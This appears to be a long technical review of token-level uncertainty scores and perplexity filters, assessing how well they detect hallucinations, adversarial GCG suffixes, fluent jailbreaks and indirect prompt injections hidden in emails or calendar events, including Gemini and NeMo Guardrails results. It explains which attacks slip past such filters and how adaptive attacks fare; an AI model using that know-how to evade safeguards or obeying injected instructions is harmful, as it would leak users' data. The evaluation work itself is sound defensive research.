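| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Semantic density measures how much of the probability lies on answers close in meaning to the one the model gave.

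Every method did worse when uncertainty had more than one source, but the errors went in opposite directions. When a question had several valid answers, the scores of correct responses rose and overlapped more with those of wrong ones, as the log N calculation predicts. For ambiguous questions, the models usually settled on one interpretation and answered it, and their scores were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions, unlike in the example of the unnamed building, where ambiguity raised the scores. A filter could therefore discard a correct answer to a request for a desert animal and keep a date for an unnamed building.

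The results behind these averages differ greatly between models. When questions had several right answers, the PRR of whole-answer surprisal barely changed for Llama 3.1 8B (0.594 to 0.585) and rose slightly for Qwen2.5. It fell from 0.707 to 0.206 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.495 to 0.284 for GPT-4.1. These two models, the most accurate of the five, account for nearly nine-tenths of the average drop. One possible reason is that a model that has learned more of the valid answers spreads its probability over more of them. The drops could also be noise, because the two models made only 83 and 44 mistakes respectively on these questions, which makes their PRR values less certain. If the first explanation is right, this failure could get worse as models improve.

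The result for ambiguity also depends on the set-up. The models asked for clarification in at most 3.5% of cases, but the prompt had told them to provide only the answer, in one short sentence, which left little room for a question. The experiment shows that token scores don't flag a model that answers an unclear question anyway. It is weaker evidence of how often a model would do so in an ordinary conversation.

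### Consistency without correctness

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a more general objection to uncertainty scores. They argue that the main methods are forms of unsupervised clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar items without labels. Clustering can show that groups are tight and well separated, but not that they correspond to anything real. Similarly, they argue, an uncertainty score can show that a model's answers are consistent but not that they are true, so a model that gives the same false answer every time looks certain.

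The comparison fits semantic entropy well because the method explicitly sorts answers into groups. It also fits methods that build a graph of similar answers and estimate the number of groups in it. It is less convincing for P(true), which asks a model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability the model assigns to the word "True". The evidence for P(true) is a plot in which the model's internal states for high and low values occupy separate regions. But the model computes that probability from its internal states, so we should expect some separation whatever P(true) measures.

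Another result from Chen and colleagues is some evidence against the claim that the methods all measure the same thing. They took the 10% of questions that each of three methods rated most uncertain and compared the sets. The overlap (shared questions divided by all questions in either set) was between 0.08 and 0.22, while two random selections would overlap by about 0.05. The methods may all fail to track whether answers are correct, but they differ considerably in which questions they rate most uncertain.

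Chen and colleagues exempt token entropy and perplexity from the clustering argument because these scores don't group answers. They add that the field moved to sampling because such scores had performed poorly on free-form text. The averages from Goloburda and colleagues show little difference between token-level and sampling-based scores. On questions with one right answer, mean token entropy had a PRR of 0.593 and semantic entropy 0.589, although semantic entropy needs several samples.

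The position paper also objects that results change with the number of samples, the sampling temperature and the rule for deciding that two answers mean the same. These criticisms apply to single-pass scores to different degrees. Such scores don't require choosing a number of samples or a rule for matching answers, but they do require choosing how to combine values across tokens, such as by taking the mean or the maximum. Many methods also require setting a window length or a penalty.

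The criticism that an internal score can't detect a falsehood the model repeats consistently applies in full when the aim is to find the model's own mistakes. The probabilities come from the same training as the answer, and the calculation uses no outside source. A separate scoring model might have learned different facts, but it may also share the error. The criticism matters much less when the aim is to find a suffix made by a search algorithm. Whether someone inserted a string doesn't depend on whether the string is true, and its improbability may be good evidence of how it was produced.

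Chen and colleagues consider the objection that uncertainty scores are supposed to describe a model's beliefs, so a confident falsehood is a fault of the model and not of the score. They accept the distinction but argue that a safety measure has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and that researchers already judge the scores by that test. Their argument seems right. Surprisal accurately measures how far a token departs from what the model predicted, but a system that uses it to judge whether an answer is true needs separate evidence that low surprisal goes with correct answers.

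They also reject the argument that high AUROC values show consistency is a good enough stand-in for correctness. In their view, easy cases dominate AUROC, but confident errors matter most. They propose measuring how many errors a score catches when it flags fewer than 0.1% of correct answers. The proposal is sensible, but the paper doesn't measure how often confident errors occur or how well token entropy would do on this test. In experiments, how well consistency tracks correctness depends heavily on the kind of text.

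### Detectors that learn from labels

If the trouble is that a score never meets the truth, one remedy is to train a detector on answers that someone has checked. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, did this for entities such as names, dates and citations. Their main detector is a linear probe, which takes the vector h that represents a token near the end of the model's layers and computes

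p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. A stronger version also trains small additions to the model's layers, with a technique named LoRA, but these can change what the model writes.

Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each entity in a long answer and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers treated the last two labels as hallucinations. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 labels. When the researchers planted errors in passages, Claude found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

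The two main probes learned from about 25,000 answers by five models, a mixture of long texts and short replies to trivia questions. Each entity's score was the highest score of any token in it, for the probes and for the untrained metrics alike. For mathematics, where there are no entities to mark, the researchers used the highest score in the whole answer. The table gives the AUROC of each method on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B:

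| Test set | Model | Token entropy | Token perplexity | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 8B | 0.742 | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| | 70B | 0.712 | 0.706 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 8B | 0.665 | 0.651 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| | 70B | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 8B | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
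| | 70B | 0.842 | 0.812 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 8B | 0.782 | 0.714 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| | 70B | 0.689 | 0.780 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On long answers, the probes detected far more hallucinations than entropy did. At thresholds that flagged 10% of the supported entities in LongFact, entropy caught 30% of the 70B model's hallucinated entities, the linear probe 65% and the LoRA probe 72%. But on the short answers in TriviaQA, entropy beat the linear probe for the 8B model, catching 86% of wrong answers compared with the probe's 76% at the same false-alarm rate.

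Long answers can correctly continue in many ways, which probably explains part of why entropy detects errors less well in them. A trivia question has one right answer, so spread-out probabilities usually mean that the model hasn't learned it. In a long essay, the model could often mention any of several people or dates next, so entropy is high before true ones as well as false ones. We would expect this from the triplet experiment, although Obeso and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly.

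The labels may also favour the probes on long answers. The same labeller marked the training and test answers, so a probe can score higher by learning the labeller's habits, including its mistakes. Entropy can't benefit in this way because it isn't trained on the labels. The probes' lead is smaller on MATH, which has reference answers. That fits this explanation, but mathematics also differs from long factual writing in many other ways. Shared labelling errors probably don't explain the whole 0.2 gap in AUROC on HealthBench, but they could explain some of it.

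Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a separate model to find errors in mathematical reasoning. Their detector, TokenHD, reads a problem and a solution and gives every token a score between 0 and 1. They built versions from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions, and four other models marked the mistaken passages. The researchers weighted the four sets of marks by how well each agreed with stronger models on a validation set, and trained on about 49,000 solutions. GPT-5 and o3, which had no part in labelling the training data, provided the test labels.

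The 8-billion-parameter version of TokenHD reached an AUROC of 0.874 to 0.900 on four mathematical benchmarks. o4-mini, the best of the four models that had labelled its training data, reached 0.788 to 0.849. The comparison somewhat favours TokenHD, because o4-mini only marked tokens as wrong or not wrong, and binary labels tend to produce a lower AUROC than graded scores.

TokenHD's AUROC covers only tokens in incorrect solutions, so it measures how well the detector finds an error once there is one. It excludes false alarms in correct solutions, which Min and colleagues report separately. On Math-500, the same detector left 98.7% of tokens in correct solutions unflagged, which still means about six flagged tokens in a 500-token solution.

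More importantly, the study has no entropy or perplexity baseline, so it shows that a trained detector can locate mistakes in reasoning, but not that token probabilities would have done worse. The MATH rows from Obeso and colleagues don't provide that comparison, since they report scores for whole answers from other models.

### The cost of labels and the value of a weak signal

Defenders of untrained scores can reply that a detector trained on labels is only as good as its labels and may fail on text unlike its training data. Both studies support this to some extent, one more than the other.

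The probes carried over well from one model to another. When Obeso and colleagues used a LoRA probe trained on one model's answers to check another's, AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on its own model. LoRA probes for three further models reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 on LongFact with only 2,000 labelled answers each. The researchers have released their data, so others can avoid some of the labelling.

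Probes transferred less well from short answers to long ones. Linear probes trained only on trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long texts, regardless of how many trivia examples they had. On LongFact, a gap of that size would put the Llama 3.1 8B probe roughly level with entropy and perplexity. Probes trained on the labels that are cheapest to collect may therefore improve little on scores that need no labels.

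TokenHD had more trouble. Min and colleagues measured it by F1, which balances the share of wrong tokens it found against the share of its flags that were correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the results for the version trained only on mathematics by GPT-4o-mini, and for one trained on a mixture that added code and solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Test material | Mathematics only | Mixed training |
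|---|---|---|
| Mathematics by GPT-4o-mini (Math-500) | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Code by GPT-4o-mini (Code-Elo) | 49.4 | 73.6 |
| Mathematics by Gemini 2.0 Flash (Math-500) | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| Code by Gemini 2.0 Flash (Code-Elo) | 22.4 | 68.2 |

Training on code largely repaired the failure on code, at the price of a new round of labelling. But adding Gemini's mathematical solutions hardly improved detection on Gemini's mathematics, so more labels of the right kind don't always solve the problem. (The detector did carry over well to solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5 7B.)

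Even the better detectors miss many errors. Obeso and colleagues describe their probes as insufficient for production use. When they stopped answers whenever a token scored too high, they lost about half of the correct answers in exchange for a meaningful reduction in hallucinations. Token entropy should therefore be compared with an alternative that is itself resource-intensive and imperfect.

Another reply is that a score too weak to use alone may add something to other evidence. Goloburda and colleagues tested hybrid methods that allow a small check of this. One of them, CoCoA, multiplies an answer's mean token entropy by its average disagreement with other sampled answers. On questions with a single right answer, entropy alone had a PRR of 0.593, disagreement alone 0.511 and the product 0.605, so the combination helped slightly. When all three versions of the questions were present, entropy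 had 0.401 and the product 0.400. Multiplying the two scores can't correct either of them when both fail for the same reasons. Like entropy, disagreement rises with legitimate variety and stays low when a model settles on one reading of an ambiguous question.

Combining entropy with other evidence is more likely to help when the two make different errors, as entropy and a trained probe might. A direct test would give the probe a token's entropy as an additional input and measure whether detection improved. Entropy isn't a linear function of the probe's input vector, so it could contribute something the probe misses. In the main experiments, Obeso and colleagues ranked entropy and the probes separately, and Min and colleagues left entropy out.

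## The case for limiting each claim to a stated kind of threat

Hu and colleagues located adversarial suffixes with few errors, while Goloburda and colleagues found that token scores rank answers badly when questions have several right answers. These results don't conflict, because the two studies tested different kinds of text. On a third view of uncertainty metrics, whether surprisal detects attacks depends on the kind of attack. Surprisal measures how improbable a text is, so it can reveal a threat only if the scoring model assigns the threat's text a lower probability than the harmless text around it.

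One such limited claim could be that GPT-2's perplexity separates English questions from suffixes that GCG generates in its default configuration. This is less exciting than "perplexity detects jailbreaks", but evidence can support it.

### Starting from the assumption

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, turned this view into a procedure and used it to audit six defences against jailbreaks. The procedure has four steps:

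1. Write down the property of attacks that the defence relies on. If its designers never stated one, work it out from how the defence operates.
2. Ask whether the threat in question has that property.
3. If it doesn't, predict what pattern the failure should leave in the data, before looking at any results.
4. Run the defence and compare the results with the prediction.

The third step matters because a defence can fail for many reasons, and a specific prediction helps to tell them apart. For example, Erase-and-Check deletes tokens from the end of a prompt and passes the rest to a safety filter, on the assumption that an attack is a harmful request plus a suffix. In the attacks that Pratap and colleagues collected, the harmful intent runs through the whole prompt, so they predicted that deleting more tokens would make no difference. The attacks succeeded 13.16% of the time whether the defence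 deleted an average of 40, 118 or 198 tokens.

Perplexity filtering rests on the assumption that attacks have unusually high perplexity. The audit tested it against "semantic" jailbreaks, which are written in fluent prose like the human-written attacks that Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed. Pratap and colleagues predicted that the perplexities of attacks and harmless prompts would overlap, or that attacks would even have lower perplexity, and that the filter would detect almost nothing at any threshold. They tested 100 prompts, mostly from public sources, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using five thresholds. The filter detected nothing in the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

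### What zero detections in 3,000 records can show

The 3,000 records come from testing 100 prompts on six models at five thresholds, so they are not 3,000 independent trials. A prompt's perplexity depends on the prompt and the scoring model, which the paper doesn't name. Changing the model under attack therefore adds no new scores, unless each model scored its own input. The extra thresholds add nothing either, since a prompt below the lowest threshold is also below the other four.

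None of the 100 prompts exceeded the lowest threshold. Zero detections in 3,000 independent trials would put the true detection rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but zero in 100 only puts it below about 3%. That is still very low, so the conclusion holds.

More seriously, the detector may not have worked at all. Pratap and colleagues describe it as a "token-ratio detector" with a ten-token window and thresholds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10, but they don't define the ratio. The thresholds can't be ordinary perplexities, because even the Declaration of Independence had a perplexity of 11.75 in the LogitScope example.

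Suppose the ratio compares a window with the whole prompt, and take the earlier example of a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 5,000 after a 20-token request. The whole prompt has a perplexity of 387. Dividing the suffix's perplexity by the whole prompt's gives 13, which exceeds every threshold. Dividing their mean surprisals gives 8.5/6.0, or 1.4, which exceeds none, so the detector would miss the attacks that perplexity filters are meant to catch. Running a few GCG prompts through the same code would have shown whether the detector catches them, but the audit's collection contained only fluent attacks.

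The result is also partly true by definition. Pratap and colleagues call a jailbreak semantic only if its perplexity is in the range of ordinary text, so a perplexity filter can't find these attacks. Knowing how many real attacks fit the definition would be more informative, but that requires measuring each prompt's perplexity, and the paper doesn't report those values.

It gives none for harmless prompts either. Pratap and colleagues nevertheless claim that the attacks score below the harmless average, and that no threshold could catch them without discarding most harmless traffic. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) does report evidence of such a reversal. It compares the perplexities of clean and adversarial passages from three question-answering collections, scored by Llama-2-7B. The AUROC was 0.548 for one collection and 0.760 for another, but 0.197 for a collection of financial texts,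 where a random clean passage had higher perplexity than a random adversarial one about 80% of the time. So reversals happen, but they depend on the harmless text as well as on the attack.

The audit's success rates are puzzling too:

| Model | Attack success with no defence | With the perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 11.0% |
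| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 52.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 11.53% |

A filter that never fires passes every prompt unchanged, so the two columns should differ only by chance. Pratap and colleagues also report that a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered another 803 records, although "token-ratio" is also their name for the detector that never fired. If the heuristic blocked those prompts, the defence stopped 27% of the attack records, and "zero detections" is misleading. Otherwise, something else cut Phi-4's rate by more than half.

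Gemma's rate most likely rose from 0% to 5% because models sample their answers, so the same prompt can succeed in one run and fail in another. The audit counts Gemma and DeepSeek among the cases where a defence made a model less safe, but a filter that blocks some prompts and leaves the rest unchanged can't do that. The fall of 1.8 percentage points in the mean could also be chance, since it would be only about 1.2 standard errors even if every record were independent.

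### Tests that include attacks the filter can catch

The audit's main conclusion is still probably right, because better-controlled tests support it. *SoK* (2025), a survey and benchmark of jailbreak defences, tested a perplexity filter against nine kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B, with Llama-2-7B as the scoring model. The filter stopped 38% of the GCG prompts and none from the other eight attacks. Since it caught some GCG prompts, the zeros can't be explained by a filter that never flags anything.

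*JailbreakBench* (2024) had found the same pattern on Vicuna. With a perplexity filter in place, GCG succeeded on 3% of requests. PAIR, in which another language model writes the prompts, succeeded on 69%, and a human-written template succeeded on 90%.

These results also show that a claim needs to specify more than the attack algorithm. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts, while the filter in *SoK* caught 38 of 100. The two tests differed in scoring model, target model and detection rule. The threshold in *SoK* was the highest perplexity among a benchmark's plain harmful requests, so a single oddly worded request could have raised it enough to let many suffixes through.

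Alshaalan and Rodrigues state their threat more carefully, restricting their claims to optimised suffixes added to a user's prompt. They leave attacks at the start of a prompt or inside retrieved documents to future work. Their 1,012 attacks come from five algorithms, several of which aim for fluent text. They chose harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of three of the fluent attacks.

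Under these conditions, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51 on six models, about chance. Using the best window length for each model raised this to 0.77 to 0.91. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that the first result follows from the matching. It shows that whole-prompt perplexity fails when harmless prompts are as improbable as the attacks, but not how often a real service receives such harmless prompts.

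### Perplexity filters for Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* covers a different threat, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that Gemini retrieves, such as an email or a calendar event, to make the model send the attacker the user's private information. In email-based tests on Gemini 1.5, the researchers applied the perplexity filter only to the retrieved text and set its threshold using harmless emails. Of their three attack methods, Beam Search produces strings of seemingly random tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP write fluent instructions.

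The filter detected none of the fluent attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash or Gemini 1.5 Pro at a false positive rate of 1%. It did much better on Beam Search:

| Beam Search attacks | Detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Made against Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 0% |
| Made against Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 1% |
| Made against Gemma 2, used on Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 0.56% |

The attack texts differ from row to row, so this isn't a clean comparison of scoring models. The researchers don't name the scoring model for each row, but each model probably scored its own input, since that needs no extra computation.

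They also tried a windowed filter, which worked best with 20-token windows. It detected 81% of attacks with no false positives and 90.5% with a false positive rate of 0.5%. They don't say which attacks these were, so it is unclear whether the windowed filter did better than scoring the whole email.

The samples may have been very small. The researchers elsewhere give the Gemini 1.5 Pro figure as 68.75%, which is exactly 11 out of 16, and the windowed results match 17 and 19 out of 21. If those were the actual counts, the 95% confidence interval for the Pro figure would run from about 41% to 89%, and the differences between rows could easily be due to chance.

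The researchers reasonably warn that code, web addresses and mathematics may naturally have high perplexity, so a single threshold might not suit every topic. But they report no false positive rates for such material. A threshold that flags 1% of emails could flag a much larger share of a programmer's prompts.

Their later test on Gemini 2.0, which used calendar events, shows another way detection rates can mislead. With the filter set to a 1% false positive rate, the most successful Beam Search text still worked in 97.8% of cases. This is compatible with detecting about 70% of attacks because it measures the best of several texts, and an attacker needs only one that gets through. If a filter independently catches each text with probability 0.75, the chance that at least one of ten escapes is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%.

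Attackers who know about a filter can adapt to it. A validation study that uses a fixed set of attacks therefore shows how well a metric detects those attacks, but may be a poor guide to how well it works after deployment. Google researchers found this when they trained Gemini 2.5 to resist hidden instructions. Existing attacks that had succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 succeeded only 18% of the time on the new model. When the researchers created new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario.

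Adapted attacks aren't always stronger than unadapted ones. Across eight defences and three attack methods, they did at least as well in 16 of 24 comparisons. Against the perplexity filter, they did worse for two of the three methods. The researchers suspect that a defence can make a good attack harder to find without making the model safer, so they recommend testing with both kinds of attack.

### The thresholds in NeMo Guardrails

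NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a software library for adding safety checks to language model applications. Its current documentation, *Jailbreak Protection*, gives default thresholds for two perplexity rules, both using GPT-2 Large as the scoring model.

The first rule divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags any result above 89.79. A prompt with a length of 3,000 scores 100 and is flagged if its perplexity is 30, but scores 1 and passes if its perplexity is 3,000. The rule therefore flags long, predictable prompts, even though NVIDIA introduces both rules by saying that jailbreaks typically have higher perplexity. It may work for long role-play scripts, but it would tend to miss a GCG suffix.

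The threshold is the mean score of jailbreaks drawn from AdvBench, ToxicChat and JailbreakChat. The harmless prompts came from the same datasets, plus 1,000 examples from Dolly-15k. On these prompts, the rule detected 31.19% of jailbreaks and flagged 7.44% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in a hundred were a jailbreak, only about 4% of the rule's flags would be correct. NVIDIA inspected the false positives and found some mislabelled examples and many prompts that resembled system prompts, so the false positive rate on simple questions may be lower.

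The second rule is closer to the filters described so far. For prompts of more than 20 words, it computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end separately and flags the prompt if either exceeds 1,845.65. NVIDIA set this threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among 50 GCG prompts. The reported detection of 49 out of 50 follows from that choice, so the result isn't an independent test.

Reusing the same prompts probably did little harm by itself. A threshold chosen this way should detect an average of 49/51, or 96%, of new prompts from the same source. It is less certain that the suffixes a deployed system encounters will resemble those 50. The false positive rate was 0.04% on NVIDIA's harmless prompts, but NVIDIA warns that both rules produce significantly more false positives on code and on languages other than English.

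High perplexity triggers the second rule and lowers the score on the first, so it can be evidence for one kind of attack and against another. A general claim that perplexity detects jailbreaks therefore makes little sense for this library.

### A narrow filter as one layer

A filter that catches only one kind of attack can still be worth having if it adds little delay and other defences cover the rest. In the *SoK* benchmark, the perplexity filter added negligible delay. NVIDIA measured average delays of 115 to 157 milliseconds on a graphics processor, but two to three seconds on an ordinary processor, which users would notice. By comparison, Alshaalan and Rodrigues measured about half a second per prompt on a high-end graphics processor for LLaMA Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe text.

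The filter's value also depends on what the other layers miss. When *SoK* tested classifiers on incoming prompts, 39% of the GCG prompts passed LLaMA Guard, 2% passed WildGuard, and none passed GuardReasoner. A perplexity filter might therefore add something to LLaMA Guard, but it could add nothing to GuardReasoner on this set of prompts. The benchmark tested each defence alone, so it doesn't show how many of LLaMA Guard's misses the perplexity filter would have caught.

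Training a model can also make a filter less useful. In the Google researchers' email scenario, with no external defence, the best Beam Search attack succeeded 74.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 4.2% on Gemini 2.5. In a calendar scenario, its success rate fell from 98.6% to zero, while a fluent attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 resisted the attacks that a perplexity filter can detect but was still vulnerable to some that the filter would miss.

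Adding a filter's flags to those of other detectors can only increase the number of attacks caught, but it also increases false alarms. If the other detectors instead check only the prompts that the filter flags, they will miss every attack the filter misses.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the second arrangement with their entropy detector, calling LLaMA Guard only for prompts that the detector flagged. The test stream contained 17,297 prompts, 724 of them with adversarial suffixes. At the thresholds with the best F1 score, the detector avoided 22% of the calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard and 17% to the second. Higher thresholds avoided 42% and 34%, with F1 unchanged to two decimal places.

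All the attacks in the stream were optimised suffixes, so these savings hold only for that threat. A role-play prompt in ordinary prose might not raise the entropy enough to trigger the detector. The system would then let it through without running LLaMA Guard, even if LLaMA Guard would have recognised it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend combining their detector with classifiers that judge meaning, but for such prompts this helps only if the classifier also checks what the detector passes.

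## Which tokens should be flagged, and how hits are counted

To test even a narrow claim about a metric, we must first decide which tokens it should flag, and we must decide this without using the metric. If "confusing" means "has an S2 near 1", then S2 detects confusing tokens perfectly, and we learn nothing about confusion. The LessWrong post that introduced S2 avoids this circularity for adversarial tokens, because the people who built the attack datasets knew where each suffix began. It has no comparable label for confusing tokens.

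### Four labels for one sentence

A token could deserve a flag for any of four reasons:

- An attacker planted it.
- People who read the text mark it as odd or wrong.
- The model makes a mistake there.
- Replacing it changes the model's behaviour.

On a GCG suffix these labels largely coincide, since an attacker planted the string, it looks like gibberish, and removing it may restore the refusal. In ordinary text they mark different tokens. Suppose a user makes a harmless request, "How many kilos is 9 stone, for my niece Saoirse's hosptial form?", and the model multiplies 9 by 14, which converts stone to pounds, and answers "126 kilos". The right answer is about 57.

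| Word | Planted by an attacker | Marked by readers | Model errs there | Replacing it changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | No | No | No | Yes |
| stone | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Saoirse | No | Perhaps | No | No |
| hosptial | No | Yes | No | No |

"Saoirse" and "hosptial" would probably have the highest surprisal and the highest S2. A metric that flags those two words has at least one hit if readers supply the labels. Both flags are false alarms if the labels mark the model's mistakes or words an attacker tampered with.

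None of the labels is as simple as it looks in the table. "Planted" is the most objective, but it covers every token the attacker typed, including suffix tokens that have no effect. Readers who don't know the Irish name may mark it as a misspelling. Blaming "stone" for the wrong answer is a guess, because the model's arithmetic could equally be at fault. The effect of replacing a word depends on the replacement. Changing "9" to "8" should change the answer, so a different answer in that case isn't a sign of confusion.

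A more useful test of confusion would replace a word with another that shouldn't affect the answer. If replacing "Saoirse" with "Emma" made the answer correct, that would be evidence that the name had disrupted the model's processing. Models often sample their answers, so the comparison would need many runs of each version.

### Target, criterion and metric

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, offer a vocabulary for keeping these choices apart. In their survey of methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty, they point out that uncertainty has no ground truth, so researchers always test a score as a stand-in for something else. That something else is the target. The criterion is the rule that decides whether a particular case has the target property, and the metric is the number that sums up how well the scores follow those decisions. (In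 this scheme AUROC is a metric and S2 is a score.)

In the example about kilos, the target could be whether the model's answer is correct, the criterion could be "within one kilo of 57", and the metric could be AUROC over many such questions. Two studies with the same target and metric can still have different results because one used a stricter criterion.

Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues counted, 146 tested scores against the correctness of the output, and 81 of those reported only ranking metrics, such as AUROC. Eleven tested whether the supplied context supported the output. Only three tested for a problem in the input, such as an ambiguous question, an unanswerable one, or text unlike the training data. According to its title, the S2 post is about detecting text of that last kind. Most of these papers provide only weak support for using a score on prompts, because their evidence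 is that it predicts wrong answers.

### What translators mark

Human error labels may depend on who makes them. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether surprisal and entropy can identify translation errors in three datasets. Two, DivEMT and QE4PE, record how professional translators edited a model's output, and any text they changed counts as an error. In the third, WMT24, annotators highlighted errors directly. QE4PE has six editors for each of its two language pairs, English to Italian and English to Dutch.

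The metric was average precision (AP). To compute it, one ranks the tokens from highest score to lowest, finds the share of marked tokens in the ranking up to and including each marked token, and averages those shares. A random ranking has an AP equal to the share of all tokens that are marked.

| Score | DivEMT | WMT24 | QE4PE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Surprisal | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
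| Entropy | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Variance of surprisal | 0.47 | – | 0.26 |
| Trained detector | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Another human editor | – | – | 0.28 |

The variance measures how much each token's surprisal changed across ten runs of the model with random parts switched off. The trained detector is XCOMET-XXL, a 10.7-billion-parameter model whose error probabilities are used as scores.

Surprisal and entropy do slightly better than chance everywhere. On QE4PE their AP is also fairly close to the average agreement between one editor's changes and another's. That comparison favours the metrics, because graded scores tend to get higher AP, as well as higher AUROC, than an editor's yes-or-no changes. On F1 at the best threshold, surprisal reached 0.32, the trained detector 0.37 and the average human editor 0.41.

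Editors varied widely in how much they changed. Among the six Italian editors, the share of marked tokens ranged from 6% to 22%, and surprisal's AP ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. Among the Dutch editors, the share ranged from 7% to 34%, and the AP from 0.12 to 0.41. The model and its translations were the same each time. The difference between an AP of 0.41 in one study and 0.12 in another may therefore reflect only how much the editors changed, so an AP means little without the random baseline.

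Some of the changes are matters of taste. The model translated "jump through extra hoops to install Google Maps" into Italian as making an extra jump. One editor changed the jump to a step and kept most of the sentence. Another rewrote it as a reflection on why iPhone users go to so much trouble. Under the study's rule, every word the second editor replaced counts as an error.

Disagreement between editors can also change which score looks best. Entropy had a higher AP than surprisal for four of the Italian editors and a lower one for another. Among the Dutch editors, surprisal was higher for two, entropy was higher for one, and the scores tied for three. All these gaps were about 0.01, so a study with one editor could have ranked either score higher. Sarti and colleagues found that with a single set of labels, the confidence intervals of the leading methods largely overlapped. When they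 counted how many editors had marked each token, the scores' correlation with that count rose as they added editors. They recommend using several annotators, which seems right for any label that depends on judgement.

To keep the labels independent of the scores, the researchers also used only editors who had seen no highlighted errors. Other editors in the original QE4PE project had worked with possible errors highlighted on screen. Highlights influence what people edit, and one set came from the variance score itself.

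Annotators mark words or characters, but models score tokens, so researchers have to convert one into the other. Sarti and colleagues count a token as an error if an annotator marked at least one character in it. If an annotator marks all of "hosptial" and the tokenizer splits it into three tokens, all three count as errors. A metric that flags only the first token then finds one error out of one if researchers count words, but one out of three if they count tokens.

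### Labels from a larger model

Annotators can't label every position in ordinary prose by whether a model should have been able to predict what came next. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to get such labels from a larger model. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", very few continuations are right, so a spread-out prediction mostly reflects missing knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. After "Vänern is", many continuations are fine, so the spread reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which no amount of training would remove.

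The researchers selected tokens at which a small model, such as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits (about 1.4 to 2.1 nats). They then ran a larger LLaMA on the same text. They labelled the small model's uncertainty as missing knowledge where the larger model's entropy was near zero, and as inherent where the larger model was about as uncertain as the small one. They then trained linear probes to predict the label from the small model's internal state alone.

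On Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, a probe for the 7B model predicted the 30B model's confidence with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.54 for the best threshold on the 7B model's own entropy. The same probe scored 0.82 on code without retraining, but a probe for Pythia, another model family, scored only 0.67.

Entropy did so badly partly because the test used only tokens with nearly the same small-model entropy. Over all tokens, the two models' entropies are strongly correlated. But the restriction also makes the result interesting, because equal entropy at two positions can have quite different causes, and the small model's internal state contains information about the cause. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because it left out tokens on which the larger model was moderately uncertain. Including them lowered accuracy from about 85% to about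 75% for the 7B and 65B pair.

The labels depend on what the larger model has learned. If neither model had learned where Vänern is, "Sweden" would be wrongly labeled as inherently unpredictable, which Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge as label noise. Their selection also excludes confident falsehoods, because when the small model assigns high probability to a wrong date, its entropy is low and the token is not sampled.

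Later work measures the gap between the models more directly with KL(q‖p), the extra surprisal a model has because its probabilities p differ from the true frequencies q. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) defines a token's total uncertainty as this term plus the entropy of q, which no model could remove, and takes q from an ideal model. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates the KL term for each context by using a stronger reference model's probabilities in place of q.

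The KL term can detect a confident mistake that comparing entropies would miss. Suppose that, for the capital of Australia, the small model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.98 and the reference model gives "Canberra" 0.98. Both entropies may be close to zero, but the KL term is at least 3.7 nats.

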